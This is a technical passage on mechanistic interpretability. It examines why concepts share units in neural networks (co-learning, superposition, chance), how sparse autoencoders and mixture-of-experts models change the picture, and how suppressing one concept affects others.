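Researchers could test these explanations by training several networks on the same data from different random initial weights. Unit 12 in one network may have the same function as unit 700 in another, so researchers would need to compare pairs of concepts instead of individual units. They could compare the overlap score of "chair" and "table" across networks, and the list of pairs with the highest scores.

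If chance alone determines sharing, these lists should have almost no pairs in common. In a network with 1,000 features and 1,000 units, 500 pairs share a unit, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so again in the next network, so the expected number of repeats is 0.5. If co-learning determines sharing, most of the pairs should recur, because the data contain the same related concepts each time.

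Superposition could pair the same features in different networks or pair them differently in each, depending on the correlations in the data. If the features are independent and equally important, the pairs should vary between networks, because nothing in the data favors one pair over another. Correlations make some arrangements better than others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with a layer that had fewer dimensions than there were classes. They found that correlations in the inputs constrain how a network arranges its features, and that networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference. They also tested whether small input changes that made one network give a wrong answer would do the same to other networks. The success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the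 networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that correlations strongly influence which features share units, so polysemantic units may group the same features in different models.

| Explanation | Concepts that share units | After training from a new seed | In a wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-learning | Related or co-occurring ones | Mostly the same pairs | Sharing can persist |
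| Superposition of independent features | Rare ones of middling importance, whatever their meaning | Mostly different pairs | Less sharing |
| Superposition of correlated features | Rarely co-occurring ones in opposite directions; often co-occurring ones in similar directions if space is tight | Mostly the same pairs | Less sharing, unless weight decay preserves it |
| Chance at initialization | Any pair | Different pairs | Less sharing, in proportion to 1/m |

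If the features that share a unit change with the random seed, that is evidence against co-learning, but it doesn't show whether the sharing comes from chance or from the superposition of independent features. Varying the network's width can help distinguish the two, because when there are more units than features, lack of space no longer forces features to share units, while chance still makes some of them do so. In a language model, however, nobody knows the number of features, so it is hard to say when there are enough units.

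The available evidence suggests that chance alone doesn't explain the overlap between related concepts. The Pythia models with 1 billion and 12 billion weights started from different random weights, yet in both, members of the same category, such as animals or vehicles, shared many expert units. This would be unlikely if the overlap were due only to chance. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, likewise report that polysemantic structures carry over between language models with different architectures and training, and conclude that superposition in these models is not random. The structures that carry over include associations that people find hard to understand, so a structure can recur across models without an obvious relation in meaning.

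Chance could still explain part of the overlap between unrelated concepts. In the Pythia study, randomly regrouped concepts shared up to 15% of the units in question. Nobody has reported whether the same unrelated pairs overlap in another training run.

Separating co-learning from the superposition of correlated features requires changing the data. For example, researchers could train one network on ordinary text and another on the same text without any passages that mention both chairs and tables. The overlap should fall if it comes from direct co-occurrence, but much of it should remain if it comes from similar contexts, such as people sitting down or moving house. The comparison would not show whether the network learned the two concepts in the same period, or whether training on one helps with the other.

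### What must be shown before inferring superposition

Because a unit can respond to several features for many reasons, Shi and colleagues define superposition without referring to units. In their definition, a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder can recover every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε. Here R² is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, and ε is a stated tolerance.

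These conditions can hold even if there are fewer features than dimensions. To show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, researchers also need to count how many features one decoder can recover and compare this number with the width. Earlier examples meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Case | Directions overlap | One decoder recovers all the features | More recoverable features than dimensions |
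|---|---|---|---|
| Plural and past tense on rotated axes | No | Yes | No |
| Two features that collided by chance, with spare units | Yes | Yes, with ReLU | No |
| Two rare features in one dimension | Yes | Yes, with ReLU | Yes |
| Chairs and tables merged into one furniture direction | Yes | No | No |

Units respond to more than one concept in all four cases, but only the case with two rare features in one dimension shows a layer representing more features than it has dimensions. In the furniture case, the layer does not keep the information that distinguishes a chair from a table, so no decoder can recover which one is present.

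The results also depend on the decoder. For the two rare features, a linear decoder has an R² of 0.5, so a researcher who used only linear decoders might wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't represent them properly. A nonlinear decoder can also fail if too many features are present at once. For example, the directions of three features 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so if all three are equally strong, the layer's activations are the same as if none were present. A claim about recovery therefore has to specify the decoder, the tolerance and how often the features occur together.

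In the toy models, researchers can read the feature directions from the weights. In a language model, they have to decide what the features are and estimate their directions, and errors in either step can make features appear to overlap or hide a real overlap. The 2020 study ranked units for 1,641 concepts but did not estimate any directions. These concepts outnumber the 1,024 dimensions in RoBERTa-Large's residual stream, but that does not establish superposition. The model had good enough detectors for only 212 of the concepts to count as acquired, and the study did not test whether one decoder could recover all of them from a single layer.

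## What shared units imply for polysemantic neurons in language models

Whether a unit shared by two concepts counts as polysemantic depends on which concepts researchers test and whether they treat related concepts as different, regardless of what causes the sharing.

### Dogs and cats, lipstick and boars

Suppose one unit is active on dogs and cats, and another on lipstick and wild boars. The lipstick unit is the one from ResNet50 mentioned earlier. Whether each unit seems to respond to several concepts depends on the list of concepts that researchers check:

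| Concepts on the list | Active for the dog-and-cat unit | Active for the lipstick-and-boar unit |
|---|---|---|
| animal, vehicle | animal | animal |
| dog, cat, boar, car | dog, cat | boar |
| dog, cat, boar, lipstick | dog, cat | boar, lipstick |

If any overlap counts as polysemanticity, the list "dog, cat, boar, car" gives the wrong impression. The dog-and-cat unit looks polysemantic, although it may just detect pets, while the lipstick unit looks monosemantic because nobody tested it on lipstick. A coarse list hides sharing, while a finer one that includes poodles and beagles would make even a perfect dog detector count as shared.

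*Neurons Speak in Ranges* nevertheless counts every unit that ranks high for more than one concept as polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require only two distinct concepts, but changing the unit's activation must affect the model's behavior for both. Olah and colleagues reserve the word for units that respond to unrelated concepts.

A program can count every overlap without anyone judging which concepts are related. Counting this way also suits people who want to edit a model. If you disable a pet unit to make a model forget dogs, you may also damage what it does with cats, and the fact that the two are related doesn't prevent that. But this definition is too broad for interpretation, because it groups a unit that has a simple description ("pets") with units that have none.

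The stricter definition avoids this but relies on human judgment. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as relative to the human vocabulary. It cites Cammarata's argument that many seemingly polysemantic units detect one coherent pattern, for which people may lack a word. This is hard to rule out for any particular unit, but the explanation would be more convincing if the proposed pattern predicted new cases, as in the test of a furniture unit on wardrobes.

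Another test is to examine which units in the layer below activate a unit. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) took the 100 images that most activated a unit and calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed, by multiplying the lower unit's activation by the rate at which the upper unit's activation changes with it. They then split the images into two groups, putting images with similar contributions together, and treated each group as a "virtual" unit. For the lipstick unit, this separated the lipstick from the boars. For another unit, it separated white spots on dark round objects from white spots on bird wings, though a person might well call these one concept.

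The sorting always produces two groups, so it can't show by itself whether a unit is polysemantic. Separate sources don't show this either, since InceptionV1's unit for left-facing and right-facing dog heads also has them. How later layers use the activation matters more. If they treat it the same way whether it came from a dog or a cat, the unit works as a pet unit in that network. If other units always have to correct its effect on cats, the case for polysemanticity is stronger.

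Some of the units that related concepts share seem to represent broad categories, as in the category test on Pythia. A high overlap score between related concepts is therefore rather weak evidence of polysemanticity in the strict sense, even though the case for co-learning is strongest for these concepts.

### Several activation ranges in one unit

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* measured sharing in GPT-2 on IMDB film reviews. It ranked units by mean absolute activation, separately for positive and negative reviews, and kept the top 30% of each ranking. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%. Independent sets would share 30% of their units, which is a Jaccard similarity of about 18%.

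The two classes share many units, but we can learn little about sentiment from this overlap because the ranking doesn't compare the classes. A unit that is highly active on any film review ranks high for both. If we ranked units by AP instead, with each class serving as the other's negative examples, the two top sets would share hardly any units, because a unit that ranks all positive reviews above all negative ones gets a high AP for the positive class and a low AP for the negative class. The amount of overlap therefore depends heavily on the ranking method, even for the same network and reviews.

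The units were also coordinates of the residual stream, so part of the sharing may come from directions that don't line up with the axes.

The paper's more interesting finding concerns how shared units behave. For a given concept, a unit's activations roughly follow a bell curve, and different concepts can have curves with different centers. A unit might usually be near 1 for sports news and near 4 for business news. The researchers assign each concept the range

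[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ is the unit's mean activation for the concept and σ is the standard deviation. For a perfect bell curve, this covers about 99% of the concept's activations.

The overlap between the ranges varies widely. In GPT-2, 67% of the comparisons between pairs of concepts from DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, showed an overlap below 25%. For AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, only 23% did, and about as many showed an overlap above 75%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 42% of the comparisons between emotions showed an overlap above 75%, and only 4% showed one below 25%. The paper describes the overlap as limited, which fits DBpedia in GPT-2 much better than emotions in Llama.

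Separate activation ranges for different concepts don't establish polysemanticity either. A unit that measures how formal a text is might be near 1 for chat messages, 3 for news and 5 for contracts. It would have a range for each concept but represent only one graded property. Even if researchers can tell concepts apart by their ranges, the network may not. A later unit that reads only this activation through a weight and a ReLU can respond to all values above or below some level, but not only to a middle range.

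### Splitting units into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder separates shared units more thoroughly because it replaces the neuron axes entirely. If the sharing arose only from how features lie across those axes, it should largely disappear.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measured how much concepts overlap in the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, the researchers took the 80 units or SAE features with the highest mean activation, then calculated the share that all concepts in a dataset had in common. For four parts of speech, this share was about 38% for the model's own units and about 18% for an SAE with roughly 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features gave less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets.

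Comparing only the top 80 features slightly favors large dictionaries, because 80 features are 0.5% of 16,000 but only 0.12% of 65,000. However, the larger SAE also had less overlap when Fereidouni and colleagues counted every active feature, so the cut-off can't fully explain the difference.

Some of the remaining overlap probably comes from features that are active on most text, which rank high for any concept when the ranking uses mean activation. Other shared features may respond to word forms, like those Ait Hou and Hwa found to blend the senses of a word. A feature can also represent something nouns and verbs have in common. The 18% therefore doesn't measure how many features are polysemantic, and the 38% had the same limitation for units.

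To look beyond shared or not shared, Fereidouni and colleagues measured how far a unit's activations differ between concepts. For k concepts, their score for one unit is

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the activations when all concepts are mixed equally, minus the average entropy within each concept. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and is on for 90% of the sentences about A and 10% of those about B. The mixture has an entropy of 1 bit and each concept has 0.47, so JSD is 0.53 and D, its square root, is 0.73. For a second unit, with shares of 60% and 40%, D is only 0.17. Both units are active for both concepts, but the first distinguishes between them far better.

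The average score for AG News rose from 0.37 for the model's own units to 0.65 with the smaller SAE and 0.71 with the larger one. For emotions, it rose much less, from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.45. The scoring rule may inflate these averages, because a unit gets the maximum score of 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. A feature active on only one sentence would therefore count as perfectly separated, and such rare features are presumably more common in large dictionaries.

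How SAEs compare with individual units also depends on which units are used. Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAEs with coordinates of the residual stream, the same kind of unit as in the IMDB result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that units inside MLPs are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as SAE features, so researchers may not need to split these units to describe a behavior compactly. A unit can still take part in many different behaviors, so sparsity in this sense doesn't make it monosemantic. But the finding does suggest that some of the problem SAEs address comes from looking at the wrong units.

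### Models that use only some of their units

Mixture-of-experts language models divide each MLP layer into many smaller networks, and a router picks only a few of them to use for each token. These networks are usually called "experts", but we call them modules here because they are unrelated to the expert units of Suau and colleagues.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared such models with ordinary ones, using 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, program code and ordinary text. For each concept, they chose the k units whose average activation differed most between positive and negative tokens, with k ranging from 1 to 64, and trained a linear classifier on those units alone. If a concept is spread over many units, a classifier using one unit should do badly and one using 64 should do much better.

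In the mixture-of-experts models, a single unit was often nearly as good as 64, while the ordinary models needed more units. Models that used a smaller share of their expert modules also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of them for each token, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the results, since OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many weights for each token. Herbst and colleagues studied models that were already trained, so differences in training data could also have contributed.

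These results show how concentrated a concept is, which isn't quite the same as how many concepts a unit responds to. For example, a unit that is active on both closing brackets and Iranian place names would be an excellent bracket detector as long as the negative examples contain few Iranian places, and the bracket classifier would not show that the unit also responds to those names.

The router's selection of tokens may also have raised the F1 scores. For each module, Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router had sent there, then reported the best module for each concept. If 90% of the remaining tokens contain the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95 without using any unit. Choosing the best result from many modules makes it more likely that the reported score comes from such a case.

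There is still good reason to expect some real effect, because a unit in a module that receives only program code can't respond to novels, whatever its weights are. Herbst and colleagues also found that whole modules tend to have narrow functions. They had a language model describe each module from the texts on which it contributed most, then had a separate run of a language model use the description to distinguish texts that strongly involved the module from texts that involved others. For most modules, the F1 score on this task was above 0.8. One module in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3 promotes the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

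When Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts to match a module's description, the module was usually among the main contributors to the predicted word. On prompts written for other modules, the router skipped it 80% of the time. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that modules are fully monosemantic, and they suggest that features could also be in superposition across several modules.

### Why concepts and units need not match

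Even an ideal dictionary need not contain one feature for each human concept. Zhang and colleagues explain why by treating both concepts and units as sets of inputs. The concept "dog" is the set of all inputs that contain dogs, and a unit represents the set of inputs that activate it. Interpreting a unit then means finding a human concept whose set resembles the unit's set.

Suppose cold, mild and hot weather have the values 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU unit has a single threshold, so it can be active above 1.5, which covers mild and hot, or below 2.5, which covers cold and mild, but it can't be active for mild alone. Together, these two units detect mild weather exactly, because 2 is the only one of the three values at which both are active. Each unit still responds to two kinds of weather, so someone who has the category "mild" but not "not cold" or "not hot" would call both units polysemantic.

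Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU units that must all be active can single out a concept only if no other input lies between the concept's points, or arbitrarily close to that region. Formally, the concept's convex hull, the smallest region that contains its points and all straight lines between them, must not touch the closure of the set of other inputs. "Extreme weather" fails this test because mild weather lies between cold and hot, so adding units to the group doesn't help.

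Combinations also allow a network to describe more concepts than it has units. With d units and at most k per concept, the number of combinations is

C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of d. For 100 units and at most two per concept, this gives 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. Not all of these pick out different inputs, so the formula is an upper limit. But it shows why a network could well use shared units on purpose-built combinations instead of reserving one for each concept.

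Trained SAEs do show the effect. On a set of photographs, the best single feature of one SAE detected tench (a fish) with an F1 score of 0.45, while requiring five features to be active together gave a score of 0.77. The result also depends on the type of SAE. With ReLU features, 13 of 15 concepts were detected best by several features together. But when the comparison also included SAEs that keep only the k strongest features for each input, a single feature from one of these SAEs gave the best overall result for 12 of the 15 concepts.

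Zhang and colleagues found few close matches between features and concepts in a language model. They checked whether any feature in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B corresponds to the first letter of a word. For each letter, they took the features active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen features roughly matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something like "b near the start", a coherent concept that wasn't among those tested.

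### What a label may claim

That feature shows that a label can pass a test on held-out examples and still be wrong about most of what activates a feature. A written rule for "b" reached an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out test tokens, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

Labels based on the strongest activations have a similar weakness. *NeuronScope* (2026) improves on single labels by having a language model list every pattern in the texts that most activate a unit, break the list into simple conditions and group these by meaning. The lipstick unit would then get separate descriptions for lipstick and boars instead of one vague label. But if boars produce only medium activations, they may not appear among the top texts, and the unit will look like a pure lipstick detector.

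Calling a unit "the dog unit" therefore claims much more than the usual evidence supports. A more defensible label would be "on these news articles, activations above 2 mostly occur at words for dogs and cats". Claiming more would require testing text about other pets and changing the unit's activation. Using a language model to help interpret units also calls for caution. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, the researchers gave the model acting as judge the class labels and told it which part of the activation range each text came from, which may have encouraged it to find a neat progression from one topic to the next.

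### Why suppressing one concept damages another

Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on dogs and 2 on cats, and adds its activation to the scores of both "barked" and "purred". If someone sets the unit to zero to make the model forget dogs, the score of "barked" falls by 3 in sentences about dogs, as intended, but the score of "purred" also falls by 2 in sentences about cats. This happens whether the unit detects pets or combines two unrelated concepts.

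Suppressing the unit only within the dog range would leave cat activations unchanged if they fall outside that range. How often they do depends on the distance between the mean dog and cat activations. If both bell curves have the same width, the dog range contains 93% of the cat activations when the means are one standard deviation apart, 31% when they are three apart, and 0.6% when they are five apart.

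*Neurons Speak in Ranges* compared zeroing whole units with zeroing only the activations in a target class's range. In GPT-2, the researchers suppressed the top half of the units for one DBpedia class at a time. Zeroing whole units lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target class and 15 on the other classes. Zeroing only the target's range lowered accuracy by 78 points on the target class and 1.5 on the others.

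In Llama-3.2-3B the damage was much greater. Suppressing 30% of the units for one news topic lowered performance on that topic by 93 points and on the other topics by 66. Range suppression reduced the loss on the other topics to 48 points, but it hardly helped with negative and positive film reviews.

Range suppression was more useful for some small grammatical distinctions. In Llama, zeroing whole units to suppress the word "has" harmed "do", "does" and "have" slightly more than "has" (36 points against 33). With range suppression, "has" lost 45 points and the others lost 4. Range suppression also did less harm to the model's general ability to predict text, though this is partly because it changes fewer activations. Suppressing an equal number of activations at random would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right range.

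Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether SAE features make more precise edits possible. Their own method, APP, estimates how likely it is that an activation came from the target concept and shrinks it by that proportion. If an activation of 3 is three times as common for dogs as for cats, the probability is 0.75 and APP reduces the activation to 0.75. The table compares APP with zeroing whole units in Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with 65,000 features. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy the target and the other concepts lost:

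| Dataset and method | Model's own units: target / others | SAE features: target / others |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, zeroing | 28 / 19 | 67 / 7 |
| News topics, APP | 36 / 1 | 62 / 2 |
| Parts of speech, zeroing | 71 / 59 | 68 / 68 |
| Parts of speech, APP | 28 / 5 | 58 / 28 |

For news topics, SAE features made both methods more selective as measured by accuracy, although zeroing them reduced the model's confidence about equally for all topics. For parts of speech, zeroing SAE features was completely unselective. This may be because the researchers selected the top 30% of features for each part of speech, while only about 93 are active on a typical token. Zeroing that many could remove most of the features that matter for any part of speech.

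Across four SAEs for Gemma, APP was more selective on SAE features than on the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. Zeroing was more selective on SAE features in only 19 of 40, about what chance would produce. Splitting units into features therefore helps mainly if the edit also accounts for how strongly each feature is active. Editing features can also harm the model's text prediction more than editing units. In a version of DeepSeek-R1, APP on news topics raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4.2 with SAE features and only 0.2 with the model's own units.

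A successful edit of one concept may not last or carry over to other settings. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to control a behavior through a component even after confirming what it does, partly because other components can take over.

### What is left of co-learning after the split

If shared units were a record of which concepts a network learned together, the record should not depend on how researchers divide up its activations. A made-up example shows that it does. The same finished network has been rewritten with three SAEs of different sizes:

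| Dictionary | Features active on dogs | Features active on cats | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | pet | pet | 1 |
| Medium | pet, dog | pet, cat | 1/3 |
| Large | dog | cat | 0 |

The network's training history is the same in every row, but the overlap falls from 1 to 0. Fereidouni and colleagues saw a similar decline with real dictionaries. So high overlap between SAE features is no better evidence of co-learning than high overlap between units, and low overlap doesn't show that the network learned the concepts separately.

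The SAE may even fail to show a category that the network represents. In the large dictionary, the pet feature may have stopped responding to dogs and cats because narrower features already respond to them, which is called feature absorption. In one of the SAEs for Gemma, Zhang and colleagues found that the main feature for words starting with "s" did not activate on 682 of them, and that 306 of these activated a feature for "st" instead. That feature also responded to "estanding", so it wasn't simply a narrower version of the "s" feature.

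A weaker version of the co-learning idea is still tenable. If a pet feature appears in dictionaries of different sizes, and suppressing it harms predictions about both dogs and cats, then the network has a common representation that it could use when learning about either animal. That would be better evidence than a list of shared units, because it identifies what the two concepts have in common. Researchers could then train the model on a new fact about dogs while suppressing the pet feature, and repeat the training while suppressing an equally strong feature that dogs and cats don't share. They could check whether the fact spreads to cats less in the first case.
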